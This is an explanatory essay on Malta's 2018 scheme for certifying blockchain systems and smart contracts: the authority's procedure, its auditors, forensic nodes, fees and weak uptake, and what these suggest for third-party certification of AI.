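# What crypto-era technology certification teaches about certifying AI systems

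## What does it mean to certify a technology, and why did states try it on blockchain?

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system, process, person or organisation meets set criteria. Familiar examples include safety marks on electrical goods and the FairTrade label on coffee. In 2018 the Parliament of Malta applied the idea to blockchain, the software behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. It set up a state body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), to decide whether to certify software after private firms had examined it. Some other governments instead made an outside technical audit a condition of running a crypto business. Both approaches rest on third-party assurance, which means evidence about a system from someone who neither built it nor relies on it. Governments now face the question of whether an outside examiner can vouch for an artificial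 intelligence (AI) system that its users cannot judge for themselves, and both approaches bear on it.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. A bank's customers trust the bank to keep its ledger correctly, whereas on a blockchain many computers, called nodes, maintain the record by following common rules about what to add. Each node builds its own copy, as Amaral explains in a text for the OECD. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (2018) describes the result as an "append-only database" that works without a central authority. Users add new entries but don't change old ones. The Maltese laws use a broader term, distributed ledger technology (DLT), which covers blockchains and similar shared databases.

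A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met. People often cite the vending machine as its forerunner, because it sells a can to anyone who inserts a coin, without a shopkeeper having to agree to the sale. A smart contract runs across the nodes of the network and can hold money. For example, two people might each pay a stake into a contract that reads the oil price from an outside data feed on a given day and sends the whole sum to whoever guessed closer.

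Now suppose the programmer has made a mistake. A contract holds the deposits of a thousand savers, and at each withdrawal it sends the money before reducing the saver's balance. A thief who requests a second withdrawal between those two steps gets paid twice, and can empty the contract by repeating this. The nodes have run the code exactly as the programmer wrote it. Every copy of the ledger shows the payments, no bank can cancel them, and the thief may be anonymous. Reversing the theft would require the thief's cooperation or an agreement among most of the people who run the network. Nobody can correct the fault unless the programmer built in a way to change the contract.

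Ordinary software can also cause large losses. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 460 million dollars in less than an hour in 2012 because of a bug in a trading algorithm. Knight could at least switch its program off. A smart contract may have no off switch, so examining it before people pay in is much more valuable than any repair afterwards. Max Ganado, a lawyer associated with the Maltese framework, justified a technology regulator on similar grounds in an article published by Ganado Advocates (2022). He argued that defective, fraudulent or negligently designed technology "is going to hurt people" because it handles data and assets that people can lose to error or theft.

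### Certifying, accrediting and licensing

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) sorts the parties to any certification by role. If a manufacturer wants a safety mark for an electric kettle, the manufacturer is the applicant, and the laboratory that tests the kettle for shock and fire is the assessor. The body that grants the mark based on the test is the certifier, and the shoppers who look for the mark are the audience. One organisation may fill two roles. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety company, both tests electrical goods and grants its own mark. A manufacturer may also grant the mark to itself, which Cihon and colleagues call self-certification. This creates an obvious conflict of interest.

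Accreditation is official approval of assessors. An accredited laboratory has shown an official body that its staff and equipment are good enough to test kettles, but this does not show whether a particular kettle is safe. A licence applies to a business, so an electrical shop may hold every permit the town requires and still sell a dangerous kettle.

Malta had all of these. The applicant was a developer who wanted a certificate for a blockchain platform or smart contract, known in law as an innovative technology arrangement (ITA). The assessor was a systems auditor, a firm that examined the system and reported to the MDIA. The MDIA was the certifier, and it also accredited the auditors, though the term in Maltese law is "registration". The audience was anyone thinking of using the system. A separate body, the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), licensed crypto businesses.

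### What a certificate is supposed to do

The people who build a system know things about it that outsiders do not, so outsiders have trouble choosing a good supplier and later checking whether it keeps its word. Cihon and colleagues argue that certification narrows this gap by passing information from insiders to outsiders. It also gives insiders a reason to do better, because they get credit for meeting the criteria and risk exposure if they fall short.

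How hard a technology is to certify depends on what the audience wants to know. Anyone can see whether a kettle boils. Other qualities, which Cihon and colleagues call credence attributes, show up only after many observations or at great expense. The fairness of a lending algorithm is one example. An applicant sees only one decision, but an organisation that collects thousands can see the pattern. Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, stay hidden from outsiders however long they watch. For example, only people with inside information can tell whether a company tested its system thoroughly before release.

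Cihon and colleagues were writing about AI, but their terms fit smart contracts well. Anyone can inspect a program on a public blockchain, but few investors can read it, and a specialist's fee may exceed what a small investor has at stake. The soundness of the code is therefore a credence attribute for most investors. How carefully a company guards the cryptographic keys that control the contract is a Potemkin attribute. A skilled assessor with enough time can evaluate the code, but checking how the keys are guarded requires access to staff, premises and records, which the applicant controls.

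Certification may misrepresent a system, because the certifier either passes one that fails the criteria or rejects one that meets them. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling, and they collect several remedies from management research: assessing continuously instead of once, using qualified and independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and making failure expensive for the applicant. They also advise against onerous assessments, which may deter good applicants. That advice is hard to reconcile with the other remedies, since repeated examination by independent experts will take up applicants' time and money.

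An accurate certificate can still be of little use if its criteria miss the goal, a problem Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling. A kettle that passes every electrical test can still scald its owner if the lid is loose. Similarly, a smart contract may do exactly what its developer promised and still leave investors with worthless tokens, because the promise described a bad investment. Cihon and colleagues trace such failures to uniform criteria that ignore local circumstances, narrow criteria that solve one problem while worsening another, and rigid rules that keep applicants from finding a better solution.

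The evidence that certification works comes from older fields. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Certified companies were more likely to have the practices the standard calls for, and companies with those practices tended to have better environmental records. Both findings are correlations. Cihon and colleagues also cite research in which firms with higher revenues took certification more seriously, so some of the benefit may reflect which firms applied. In 2021 there was much less evidence about certifying AI. Cihon and colleagues rate the accuracy with which third parties can certify AI systems as "medium" in their text and "high" in their summary table, and both ratings are their own judgement.

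### Three laws for a "Blockchain Island"

Malta's government, under Prime Minister Joseph Muscat, wanted to attract the blockchain industry. On 16 February 2018 it opened a public consultation on creating a new authority and certifying distributed ledger technology (DLT) platforms. According to Mondaq's *Malta – a leader in DLT Regulation*, Silvio Schembri, the parliamentary secretary in charge, said the aim was to offer legal certainty in an unregulated field and to make the country a "natural destination" for businesses. Joshua Ellul, a University of Malta academic who later chaired the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), told Firbank in an interview that he and his colleagues approached the government "obviously sceptical", wondering how anyone creates a blockchain island. The government then asked them to help review and draft the legislation.

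Ministers presented three bills in April. The Malta Independent (2018) described certifying DLT platforms as one of the new authority's key functions. Parliament voted unanimously for the bills at second reading, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Maltese Parliament Passes Three Blockchain Bills into Law*. The bills passed in July, less than five months after the consultation opened.

The *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (2018) created the MDIA and gave it two jobs that are in tension. The authority had to "foster, promote and facilitate" the use of innovative technology arrangements and look after Malta's reputation in the field. It also had to protect users and set minimum standards of quality and security. The public it had to protect included users in any country, which made sense for a small state seeking business abroad. The minister for the digital economy appoints the authority's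 board for terms of one to three years.

The *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018) allowed the MDIA to certify a system for stated purposes, features or behaviours. A certificate for one purpose did not count for any other. Before the MDIA could issue a certificate, a registered auditor with no ties to the system's owners or operators had to review the software and give a positive assurance. Certificates lasted two years.

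Two of the Act's conditions addressed the problem of irreversible code. Every certified system needed a technical administrator, a registered person or firm able to intervene in it, and built-in features for intervening when users suffered a material loss or someone seriously broke the law. Users also had to have access to a description of the system's purposes and limits in intelligible English, which prevailed over the code wherever the two conflicted. This gave a wronged user an argument in court but could not change what the nodes had already recorded, which is presumably why Parliament also required an administrator.

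The *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (2018), in force from 1 November that year, regulated businesses. Nobody could provide crypto services in or from Malta without a licence from the MFSA. To get one, a company had to show that its owners and managers were "fit and proper" and that its management and controls were sound. Anyone offering a new crypto asset to the public had to register a whitepaper describing the offer and was liable for losses investors suffered because of untrue statements in it. The Law Library of Congress puts the maximum penalties under the Act at six years in prison and a fine of 10 million euros or three times the profit.

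Approving a system and approving a business overlapped more than this division suggests. The MDIA also had to be satisfied that the managers and large shareholders behind a certified system were fit and proper, and the MFSA asked licence applicants to describe their systems and security protocols. Certification was voluntary, but Chambers and Partners point out that another regulator could require it. According to Ellul and colleagues, the MFSA later required MDIA audits for crypto businesses.

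Schembri promised that the laws would make Malta "the first world jurisdiction to provide legal certainty to this space". Writing as the MDIA's first chief executive, Stephen McCarthy said in *Malta's journey towards becoming the world's first Blockchain Island* that the framework would bring transparency and certainty as society came to trust certified platforms. In September 2018 Muscat told the United Nations General Assembly that cryptocurrencies were "the inevitable future of money", as MaltaToday reported in *Muscat makes pitch for a digital revolution in his United Nations address*.

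These statements combine three aims that are better considered separately. Legal certainty means knowing which rules apply, and a parliament can provide it without anyone examining the software. Well-founded trust in a platform requires that someone competent has examined its software. The third aim, attracting companies, can conflict with protecting users. A lenient certificate might attract many firms and protect nobody, while a strict one might protect a few users well but attract hardly any business. Whether the Maltese scheme succeeded therefore depends in part on which aim it is judged by.

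### Malta as evidence for AI

Malta faced conditions in 2018 that resemble those around AI. The technology was new, few people had the expertise to examine it, and most buyers could not judge it. Private auditors did most of the examining, and the state certified the result. The two fields are also directly linked. In 2021, Ellul, McCarthy and their co-authors proposed certifying AI under the same largely voluntary model, and the MDIA's *Annual report* for 2025 names the authority as Malta's lead body for the European Union's AI Act. Enough time has passed since 2018 to examine what happened as well as what the drafters intended.

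It is unclear how far Malta's experience applies elsewhere. The country had fewer than half a million inhabitants, as BreakerMag's *The Maltese PM Thinks Blockchain Is the Future* (2018) noted, and its voluntary scheme depended heavily on foreign companies wanting its certificate. Factors other than the scheme's design could have deterred them. Firbank mentions a sharp fall in crypto prices, very limited investment from local banks and Muscat's forced resignation after the murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. With only one country to study, it is hard to separate these influences from the effect of the rules.

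Much of the written record also comes from people who built or ran the scheme. In *Regulating blockchain, DLT and smart contracts*, Ellul, Galea and colleagues (2020) call the scheme a world first, arguing that most other countries had regulated the financial side of crypto but not the technology. McCarthy and Ganado are among the co-authors. Such sources are reliable on what the rules were and why their drafters wanted them, but less reliable on how well the rules worked.

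Finally, the technologies themselves differ. A smart contract's behaviour follows from its code, so an auditor who reads the code carefully enough can in principle find the fault. Ellul and colleagues conceded in 2021 that with many AI techniques, someone can understand the code and the algorithm and still not know what the system has learnt.

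## How did Malta's certification scheme work?

The MDIA reviewed applications in two rounds. It first looked at the plan and the people behind it, then sent the applicant to a private auditor, whose report it considered in the second round. Parliament had set the criteria for a certificate in the *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, 2018*, which took effect on 1 November that year, according to Mondaq's *Virtual Financial Asset Act And Innovative Technology Arrangements And Services Act* (2018). The MDIA set out the detailed procedure in guidelines, which it published as drafts for consultation between September 2018 and February 2019. The final versions may differ on some points.

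Ellul and colleagues explain that a legal notice amended Parliament's Act in October 2020 to extend it to critical systems. By June 2024 Malta also had separate regulations on certification, the *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services (ITAS) Certification Regulations* (2024). The original procedure of 2018 and 2019 may therefore differ from today's.

Suppose a small company has written a smart contract for people who buy used cameras from strangers online. A buyer pays 400 euros into the contract, which holds the money until the courier's computer reports a delivery and then pays the seller. If no report arrives within fourteen days, the contract refunds the buyer. Few buyers or sellers can read the code, so the company applies for a certificate.

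### The application and the blueprint

Anyone unsure whether a system qualified for certification could ask the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) for a ruling. Under the draft rules in its *MDIA Circular No.2* (2018), applicants had to explain why they wanted a certificate, what entitled them to apply and who governed the system. A company that owns its software can easily show a right to apply, but a public blockchain may have no owner.

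The system also needed a real connection to Malta. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority proposed in *MDIA Circular No.3* (2018) to look at how many people worked on the system in Malta, how much of the development took place there and whether managers ran the business from there. A Maltese company registration, a Maltese auditor or a programme of internships would count in the applicant's favour but would not be enough.

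Foreign applicants had to appoint a resident agent, a person living in Malta who dealt with the authorities for them. The agent signed and filed forms, received official notices and represented the applicant in Maltese court proceedings. Agents were personally liable for an applicant's breaches only if they had accepted liability in writing or had knowingly or recklessly made a false declaration.

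The central document was the blueprint, the applicant's written description of the system, against which the auditor later checked the code. The MDIA asked for it under seven headings. The camera company might fill them in like this:

| Heading | Entry for the payment contract |
|---|---|
| Purposes: why the system exists | Strangers can trade without trusting each other with the money. |
| Qualities: what it offers users | The seller gets paid only after delivery. Otherwise the buyer gets a refund. |
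| Aspects: what the certificate covers | The contract itself, but not the courier's computer, the company's website or the blockchain underneath. |
| Features: what it does and with which data | It reads the courier's reports and counts fourteen days from payment. An administrator can freeze it and send a held sum to that sale's buyer or seller, but to nobody else. |
| Attributes: how it is built | The code is public. Replacing it takes the agreement of both the company and the administrator. |
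| Behaviours: how it responds to the unexpected | If the courier sends conflicting reports, the contract keeps the money and alerts the administrator. |
| Limitations: what it cannot do | It cannot tell whether the parcel contains a camera. |

The last entry matters a good deal to buyers because the courier reports only that a parcel has arrived. A seller who sends a brick instead of the goods still gets paid, and the contract has worked exactly as its blueprint specified.

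The MDIA gave a simpler example, a contract that forwards a tenth of each payment to a charity and the rest to the merchant. Even for this contract, the applicant would have to describe the underlying blockchain, including how its nodes reach agreement and where control over it is concentrated. The certificate would cover only the contract, but the contract depends on the blockchain to run properly.

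### The authority's own checks

Along with the blueprint, the company sent the MDIA proof of identity, a chart of its ownership, a business model and a letter appointing its technical administrator. Its managers, and anyone holding more than a quarter of the shares, filled in a questionnaire on whether they were "fit and proper". The company also had to explain how it would comply with the laws on money laundering, personal data and consumer rights, and whether it would use software or staff to do so. For example, the camera company might have an employee check each customer's identity before the customer could use the contract. If an applicant left gaps in the paperwork for a month without explanation, the MDIA closed the file.

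Once satisfied, the MDIA sent the applicant a letter of intent, but not yet a certificate. In the letter, it told the applicant to appoint an auditor and indicated the type of audit. It could also list problems that might still prevent certification. For example, it might ask the camera company who compensates a seller when the courier forgets to report a delivery.

Under the Act, an application counted as refused if the MDIA did not decide within three months, and the applicant could then appeal. But the draft procedure gave auditors up to three months for their report alone. The two periods were compatible only if the letter of intent counted as a decision or the MDIA timed each stage separately.

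### Who could act as an auditor

The applicant chose and paid the auditor, which could affect the auditor's independence. The auditor had to be on the MDIA's public register. After accepting the job, the auditor told the MDIA, declared that it had no conflict of interest and sent in the applicant's consent to share information. It then waited for a "green light", which the MDIA gave once it was satisfied that the auditor was competent to examine that particular system.

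The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *MDIA Circular No.1* (2018) set out draft conditions for auditors to join the register. Auditors could be individuals or organisations, but had to be based in the European Union or the wider European Economic Area and have professional indemnity insurance of at least one million euros. Citizens of those countries had to own and control more than half of any auditing organisation.

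The MDIA judged technical skill by the team as a whole. Between them, its members needed:

- a qualification at degree level in computing or information security;
- a professional certificate in IT auditing, risk or security;
- experience of auditing to a recognised standard;
- two years' work, within the previous three, on the kinds of technology they would examine.

The experience requirement was demanding in 2018, when Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, was only three years old. The MDIA reserved the right to relax it for unfamiliar technology.

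Much of this expertise was to come from subject-matter experts, the named individuals who did the technical work. The MDIA expected each auditor to employ or subcontract at least two. Every expert needed three years' relevant experience in the previous seven, or five in the previous ten, and had to pass a competence assessment and attend an interview. Those who did security testing also needed a recognised certificate in it. Each expert signed the audit report for the part he or she had examined, and an auditor that lost an expert had to update its registration. Naming individuals presumably made it harder for a firm to win approval by presenting its best specialists and then send others to do the audit.

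An auditor's registration lasted two years and required at least 20 hours of training a year. The MDIA could inspect an auditor's files and remove the auditor from the register, normally after allowing 25 days for objections. It could act immediately if the auditor failed to report a conflict of interest, received three reprimands for poor work, or, through malice or gross negligence, failed to disclose a serious failure in a system.

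### What the auditor compared

Auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts. The MDIA based its checklist on five principles: security, accurate processing, availability, confidentiality and the protection of personal data. It drew partly on SOC 2, a set of American guidelines for auditing companies that handle other people's data.

Much of the list concerned the organisation. For instance, the auditor had to check whether the company screened new staff and had a procedure for security incidents. The experts reviewed and tested the code to see whether it did what the blueprint described, and in a separate examination they looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

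The camera company's blueprint provides for a refund fourteen days after payment. Suppose the code instead counts from the seller's latest shipping notice, and a seller can file any number of notices. A dishonest seller could then keep the buyer's money locked up indefinitely. An expert who compares the code with the blueprint should notice the mismatch, and the company would have to correct one or the other, though changing only the blueprint wouldn't help the buyer.

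The MDIA also expected auditors to record a hash of each file they examined. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The MDIA could later use the hashes to check whether a company was still running the version the auditor had seen.

### Type 1 and Type 2 audits

In a Type 1 audit, the auditor gave an opinion on whether, as of a single date, the applicant had described the system fairly and designed suitable safeguards for it. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also judged whether the safeguards had worked over a period.

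Suppose the camera company requires two managers to approve any change to the connection with the courier. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor reads the procedure and decides whether it would prevent an unauthorised change if people followed it. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor samples the changes made during the period and checks whether two managers approved each one. In the MDIA's example of this method, an auditor inspects 25 requests for access to a system and finds that two lack a record of authorisation because of an outage. The auditor must report those exceptions even after concluding that the company met the objective overall.

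A system that had not launched, or had run for less than six months, began with a Type 1 audit. It then had a Type 2 audit about six months after launch and every year after that. Systems that had run for six months went straight to a Type 2 audit. The camera company would therefore get its first certificate before anyone had examined how the contract behaved with real customers.

In February 2019 the MDIA proposed a stricter regime for risky systems in its *Enhanced Systems Audit/or Guidelines*. Until then it had applied the same requirements to a small information store and to a system in a high-risk licensed business. An enhanced audit would be required if a failure could endanger people's health or safety, directly or by damaging critical infrastructure, or if another regulator wanted extra scrutiny for that type of activity. The applicant would have to add a risk assessment to the blueprint,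 and the system would undergo a Type 2 audit at least every six months.

Only a registered auditor within a larger organisation could do the audit. The organisation needed at least 250 employees, annual revenue of at least ten million euros over the previous three years, and insurance of at least five million euros. These conditions would have made it more likely that a negligent auditor could pay for the harm, but they did not test skill at examining software, and they excluded small specialist firms.

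A system could also move into the stricter category later. If the value of sales through the payment contract rose far beyond what the company planned, its technical administrator might have to tell the MDIA that the risk had increased. The company would then have three months to register the contract again under an enhanced audit. The MDIA lists the enhanced audit among its guidelines, separately from its consultation papers, which suggests that it adopted the proposal in some form.

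### The log and the emergency brake

Audits happened at intervals, so the MDIA also required each certified system to have a forensic node, a separate, secure and continuous log of what the system did. The draft rules required the node to be in Malta and available around the clock. It had to record the system's behaviour in real time, according to Mondaq's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Sets Out Purpose And Requirements Of Forensic Node*. An applicant who could not build a node had to give the MDIA technical reasons and find another way to keep the same information in Malta, up to date and safe from tampering, according to the same article.

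For the payment contract, the node would log every deposit, courier's report, payout and refund, along with anything the administrator did. Suppose a seller complains that the contract refunded a buyer who had already received the camera. The blockchain shows the refund but may have no record of a courier's report that never reached it. With a well-designed node, an investigator could see whether the report arrived late, in the wrong format or not at all.

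The technical administrator was responsible for stopping a loss in progress, which a log could not do. Before certification, the administrator had to show the MDIA that the power to intervene existed and worked as intended, and the auditor had to confirm it. The administrator could work through approved delegates or automated systems, but someone had to hold the post at all times.

Suppose a thief breaks into the courier's computer and sends false delivery reports, so the contract starts paying for cameras nobody has received. The administrator freezes the contract, informs the MDIA immediately and keeps a record of each step. Buyers whose money is still in the contract can get it back, but the administrator cannot recover what the contract has already paid out. If the administrator does not step in and has no good reason, the Act provides for the MDIA to intervene. Someone who steals the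 administrator's keys could misuse the power to freeze payments, so the camera company's blueprint allows the administrator to send a held sum only to the buyer or seller concerned.

The MDIA soon conceded that some systems, the ones hardest to correct, could not have such a brake. In September 2018, two months after the Act passed, it proposed an amendment that would let it certify them anyway if the applicant clearly justified the lack of one. The applicant would instead have to warn users in the terms of service, and the certificate would state that the system did not meet the requirement.

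The rule that the English description prevailed over the code mattered when these safeguards missed something. If the auditor had overlooked the fault in the fourteen-day clock, a buyer could cite the published refund promise in court and argue that the company owed her 400 euros. Meanwhile, the contract would keep holding her money until the administrator intervened. The English text also prevailed over any translation, including one into Maltese.

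### The certificate, later changes and renewal

After the audit, the applicant sent the report to the MDIA. The MDIA relied on the auditor's opinion on whether the system met reasonable standards, but checked for itself whether the applicant had dealt with the problems listed in the letter of intent. If satisfied, it entered the system in a public register and issued a numbered certificate, which the applicant had to display where users could read it. The MDIA could suspend the certificate if the applicant did not launch the system within twelve months.

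Under the Act, the MDIA could issue a conditional certificate if technical difficulties kept a system from meeting a requirement quickly. This applied only to public blockchains that anyone can join and to systems already running or nearly finished when the law took effect. The certificate came with an agreed timetable for fixing the problem. A registered auditor had to confirm the difficulty before the certificate was issued and later confirm that it had been fixed.

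Certified software could change, but any alteration to audited code, even a one-line correction, counted as a material change. Under the Act, the holder had thirty days to report it. The report had to include either declarations from the auditor and the technical administrator that their earlier assurances still held, or a fresh review of anything new. In September 2018 the MDIA proposed to tighten these rules. The holder would need approval before making a change unless an auditor confirmed that it left the last audit opinion intact. Replacing the technical administrator, a manager or a major shareholder would always need prior approval.

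If the camera company wants to add a second courier, it must therefore return to an auditor. If the auditor finds that the existing opinion still stands, the company can make the change and report it within thirty days. Otherwise it must wait for the MDIA's answer. The draft had no separate track for urgent repairs, so a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have needed a quick answer from its auditor or the MDIA.

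Certificates lasted two years. To renew, the holder had to apply three months before expiry, submit new audits and declarations, and pay the full fee again. Parliament protected holders from sudden rule changes. New MDIA guidelines applied only from the first review at least six months after their publication, unless the holder agreed to an earlier date.

### Fees and fines

The MDIA put its proposed charges out for consultation on 26 September 2018.

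| Proposed charge | Euros |
|---|---|
| Processing an application, first stage | 2,000 |
| Processing an application, with the audit report | 3,000 |
| Certificate for two years, and each renewal | 40,000 |
| Processing each later audit report | 3,000 |
| Registering an auditor with up to five experts, two years | 22,500 |
| Registering a technical administrator, two years | 15,000 |
| Appointing a resident agent | 250 |
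| Reporting a change to the software | 1,000 |
| Fine for making a change without the required approval | up to 10,000 |
| Fine for not reporting a change | up to 7,500 |
| Fine for reporting a change late | up to 2,500 |

The government published the enacted version, the *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services (Fees) Regulations, 2018*, as Legal Notice 355 on 2 November 2018. *Voluntary Certification*, an undated guide for applicants by the law firm Gonzi & Associates, lists fees of 3,000 euros on submission of the audit report, 40,000 for the certificate and 250 for a resident agent. These match the proposal, so the main charges probably passed into law unchanged. The fines in the table are the proposed amounts. Legal Notice 268 of 2023, which the Malta Digital Innovation Authority cites as the basis for its fees, later amended the regulations, so the 2018 amounts may no longer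 apply.

At the proposed rates, the camera company would owe the MDIA 45,000 euros for its first certificate, not counting what it paid its auditor and administrator. If it earned a one per cent commission on each 400-euro camera, it would need to handle 11,250 sales to cover that sum. The MDIA evidently saw that this would be hard for small firms, because it asked in the same consultation for views on rebates for start-ups. The largest proposed fine was only a quarter of the price of a certificate, so a holder that changed its code without permission probably had more to fear from losing the certificate than from the fine.

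## Did anyone use Malta's scheme?

It is unclear how many developers, if any, obtained a certificate from the MDIA. Neither its *Annual Report 2022* nor its *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* gives a number. The MDIA's accounts and its shrinking list of approved auditors point to weak demand, and its changes to the scheme from 2020 suggest it saw the same problem.

### Looking for a count

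Under the 2018 procedure, the MDIA entered every certified system in a public register. The MDIA's *Recognitions* page now describes eight kinds of approval, including the registration of auditors and technical administrators. It has no separate heading for the original certificates and names no certified system. The page is weak evidence about earlier years, because certificates lasted only two years. One issued in 2019 and never renewed would have expired in 2021, and the MDIA may have removed it from its website.

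Annual reports for other years may contain a figure. The contents lists of the MDIA's *2019 Annual Report and Financial Statements* and its 2020 and 2021 reports show no chapter on certificates, but its *Annual Report 2024* has a chapter on recognitions. Kenneth Brincat, who was running the MDIA by 2022, told Camilleri Clarke, in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, that "more and more businesses are coming to us requesting certification". He gave no number, and businesses that ask about a certificate may decide against it once they learn the price.

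### What the accounts suggest

The fees the MDIA collected give an indirect measure. Its report for 2022 includes these figures, in euros:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from its own operations | 108,500 | 20,000 |
| Government funding | 2,153,333 | 2,403,333 |
| Other grants | none | 600,000 |
| Spending on staff | 774,655 | 880,918 |
| Spending on publicity, publications and conferences | 331,625 | 428,435 |

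The authority earned about 5 per cent of its revenue from its own operations in 2021 and less than 1 per cent in 2022. In 2022 it spent 21 times as much on publicity and events as it earned from its services.

The MDIA did not break down the revenue from its operations, which may include registration fees from auditors and technical administrators as well as certificate fees. At 2018 prices, a first certificate cost 45,000 euros including processing, and a renewal only slightly less, so the revenue for 2021 could have covered two certificates at most. It could also have come entirely from other fees, since registering an auditor cost up to 22,500 euros at the proposed rates.

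The MDIA probably issued or renewed no certificate at full price in 2022. The 20,000 euros for that year is half the price of a two-year certificate, so the authority might have sold one and counted half the fee in each year. But money received in advance normally appears in accounts as deferred income, and all of the MDIA's deferred income came from grants.

This inference could be wrong. The MDIA may have given discounts, and its accounts also include about 100,000 euros a year in unexplained "other income". The figures also don't cover 2019 and 2020, when the scheme was new and the government was promoting it heavily.

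### Five auditors, then one

Nobody could get a certificate without an approved auditor, and no auditors were approved in the first six months after the law took effect. The MDIA's *Systems Auditor Certificate* (2019) for KPMG, the accounting firm, is dated 23 May 2019 and lists the firm's expertise in areas such as cryptography and smart contract review, and its experience with Ethereum and Bitcoin. A week later, The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019) described BDO, another accounting firm, as among the first to be approved.

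When the MDIA announced the first approved auditors, it promised more "in the coming weeks". PricewaterhouseCoopers and STIS Group also joined the register, and Fact Technologies became the fifth firm on it. The MDIA welcomed the fifth approval, saying it gave applicants a choice of auditors.

Most of the firms did not stay registered for long. Registrations lasted two years, so KPMG's expired on 23 May 2021. That year BDO Malta announced that it was the only business in the country whose registration the MDIA had renewed. By mid-2026 BDO was no longer registered either, and the MDIA's *Systems Auditors* page listed only one firm, RNG Labs International.

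A firm that expected plenty of audits would probably have paid to stay on the register, so the departures suggest that there was too little work, though some firms may have been waiting for a decision when BDO made its announcement. Besides voluntary certification, the auditors could get work from crypto businesses, which needed them when applying to the MFSA for a licence. According to the MFSA's *Annual Report 2021*, the first of these businesses received their licences only in the first half of 2021. The auditors' first two-year registrations were running out at about the same time.

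A short register of auditors also makes a scheme less attractive to applicants. If only one firm can do the audit, applicants can't compare prices, and they have to wait if the firm is busy or has a conflict of interest. Brincat acknowledged a shortage of blockchain and AI skills in Malta, so a new auditor might have struggled to find staff even with plenty of applicants.

### A sandbox for small firms

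On 1 July 2020, just over a year after approving its first auditors, the MDIA proposed a sandbox. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with lighter requirements than usual. The law firm GTG summarised the plan in *MDIA Launches Consultation On Technology Driven ITA Sandbox* (2020). The MDIA conceded that its scheme was hard for small companies to enter. It acknowledged that the cost of a full audit was a barrier and that companies had trouble launching a product before it was certified.

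Participants would still need a forensic node and an independent audit of some parts of the system. Other requirements could wait until the product was further along. The MDIA preferred to appoint the evaluators itself, because hiring them could add to a small company's costs. It also planned to limit the number of participants so that it could monitor them all.

The camera company could have entered the sandbox with a few trial customers and had someone examine its fourteen-day refund clock before it paid for a full certificate. According to BDO Malta's *The MDIA Launches a Technology Assurance Sandbox*, a company could stay for up to two years.

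In 2022 the MDIA introduced a second version of the sandbox, with a new role for technical experts. An expert assesses the product at agreed milestones, recommends improvements, and meets regularly with the company and the MDIA. This is useful to a start-up, but it makes the expert partly an adviser, who may be slow to find fault with a design they recommended. A completed sandbox programme is therefore weaker evidence about a product than the opinion of an auditor who had no part in designing it.

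It is also easier to become a technical expert than it was to become an auditor. An auditor's team had to combine a degree with a professional certificate and recent experience. Under the MDIA's *Technical Expert Natural Person* guidelines (2026), which are for individuals, a relevant degree-level qualification is one of several ways to meet the qualifications requirement.

### From certificates to graded recognition

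The MDIA also widened the range of technologies it could certify. According to MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, Legal Notice 389 of October 2020 let it consider software unrelated to blockchain if a failure could do serious harm, such as loss of life, heavy financial losses or damage to the environment. A hospital program that calculates drug doses might have qualified. The MDIA also offered certificates for AI systems.

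By 2022 the authority was planning to replace the original scheme altogether. In its report for that year, it said it wanted to work "with" innovative businesses rather than "against" them by regulating their technology, and to put more emphasis on policy and guidance. It consulted on a framework that would cover both new and traditional technologies at different levels of risk. The MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* has four levels:

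- Level 0 is a self-assessment designed for a particular sector.
- Level 1 is the sandbox.
- Level 2 is a technology review.
- Level 3 is technology assurance, the highest level.

In 2022 the MDIA and its partners offered online shops an easy first step, a cybersecurity self-assessment derived from the planned framework. It had about 50 questions and took a couple of hours to answer. A shop could learn about its weaknesses and get an acknowledgement from a national authority to show its customers, without an outside audit.

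Applicants choose the level of assessment and the criteria. This should make recognition affordable for more companies, but it also makes recognition harder to interpret. A customer who sees that the MDIA has recognised a product has to find out whether the company filled in a questionnaire or someone independent tested the product. The 2018 certificate was much more expensive, but every holder had to pass an outside audit.

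The sandbox had ten active applications in 2025, according to the MDIA's report for that year. Two companies were continuing from earlier years and three left after completing their milestones. Of the five new applicants, two joined, one withdrew and two were still waiting for a decision at the end of the year. The MDIA also handled nine applications from technical experts, approving two new ones, renewing six and rejecting one. It gave no figures for the two higher levels of the framework, so it is unclear whether any company paid for the more demanding assessments.

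These numbers are small for an authority with 44 employees, but by then most of its work was not certification. In 2025 it was responsible for applying the European Union's AI Act in Malta, ran digital skills programmes and opened a national supercomputing facility. Its workforce had roughly doubled since 2022, but that growth reflects the work the government kept giving the MDIA and is not evidence that developers wanted its certificates.

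### Why was demand so weak?

Poor conditions in the crypto market were probably not the main obstacle to applications. Prices fell sharply in 2018, just as Malta was passing its laws, and a developer short of money might have put off buying a certificate. But a boom should then have brought more applicants, and in 2021, when Bitcoin reached record prices, the MDIA's revenue could have come from two certificates at most. The market and the revenue both fell in 2022, which is consistent with the market affecting demand, though two years are too few to establish a pattern.

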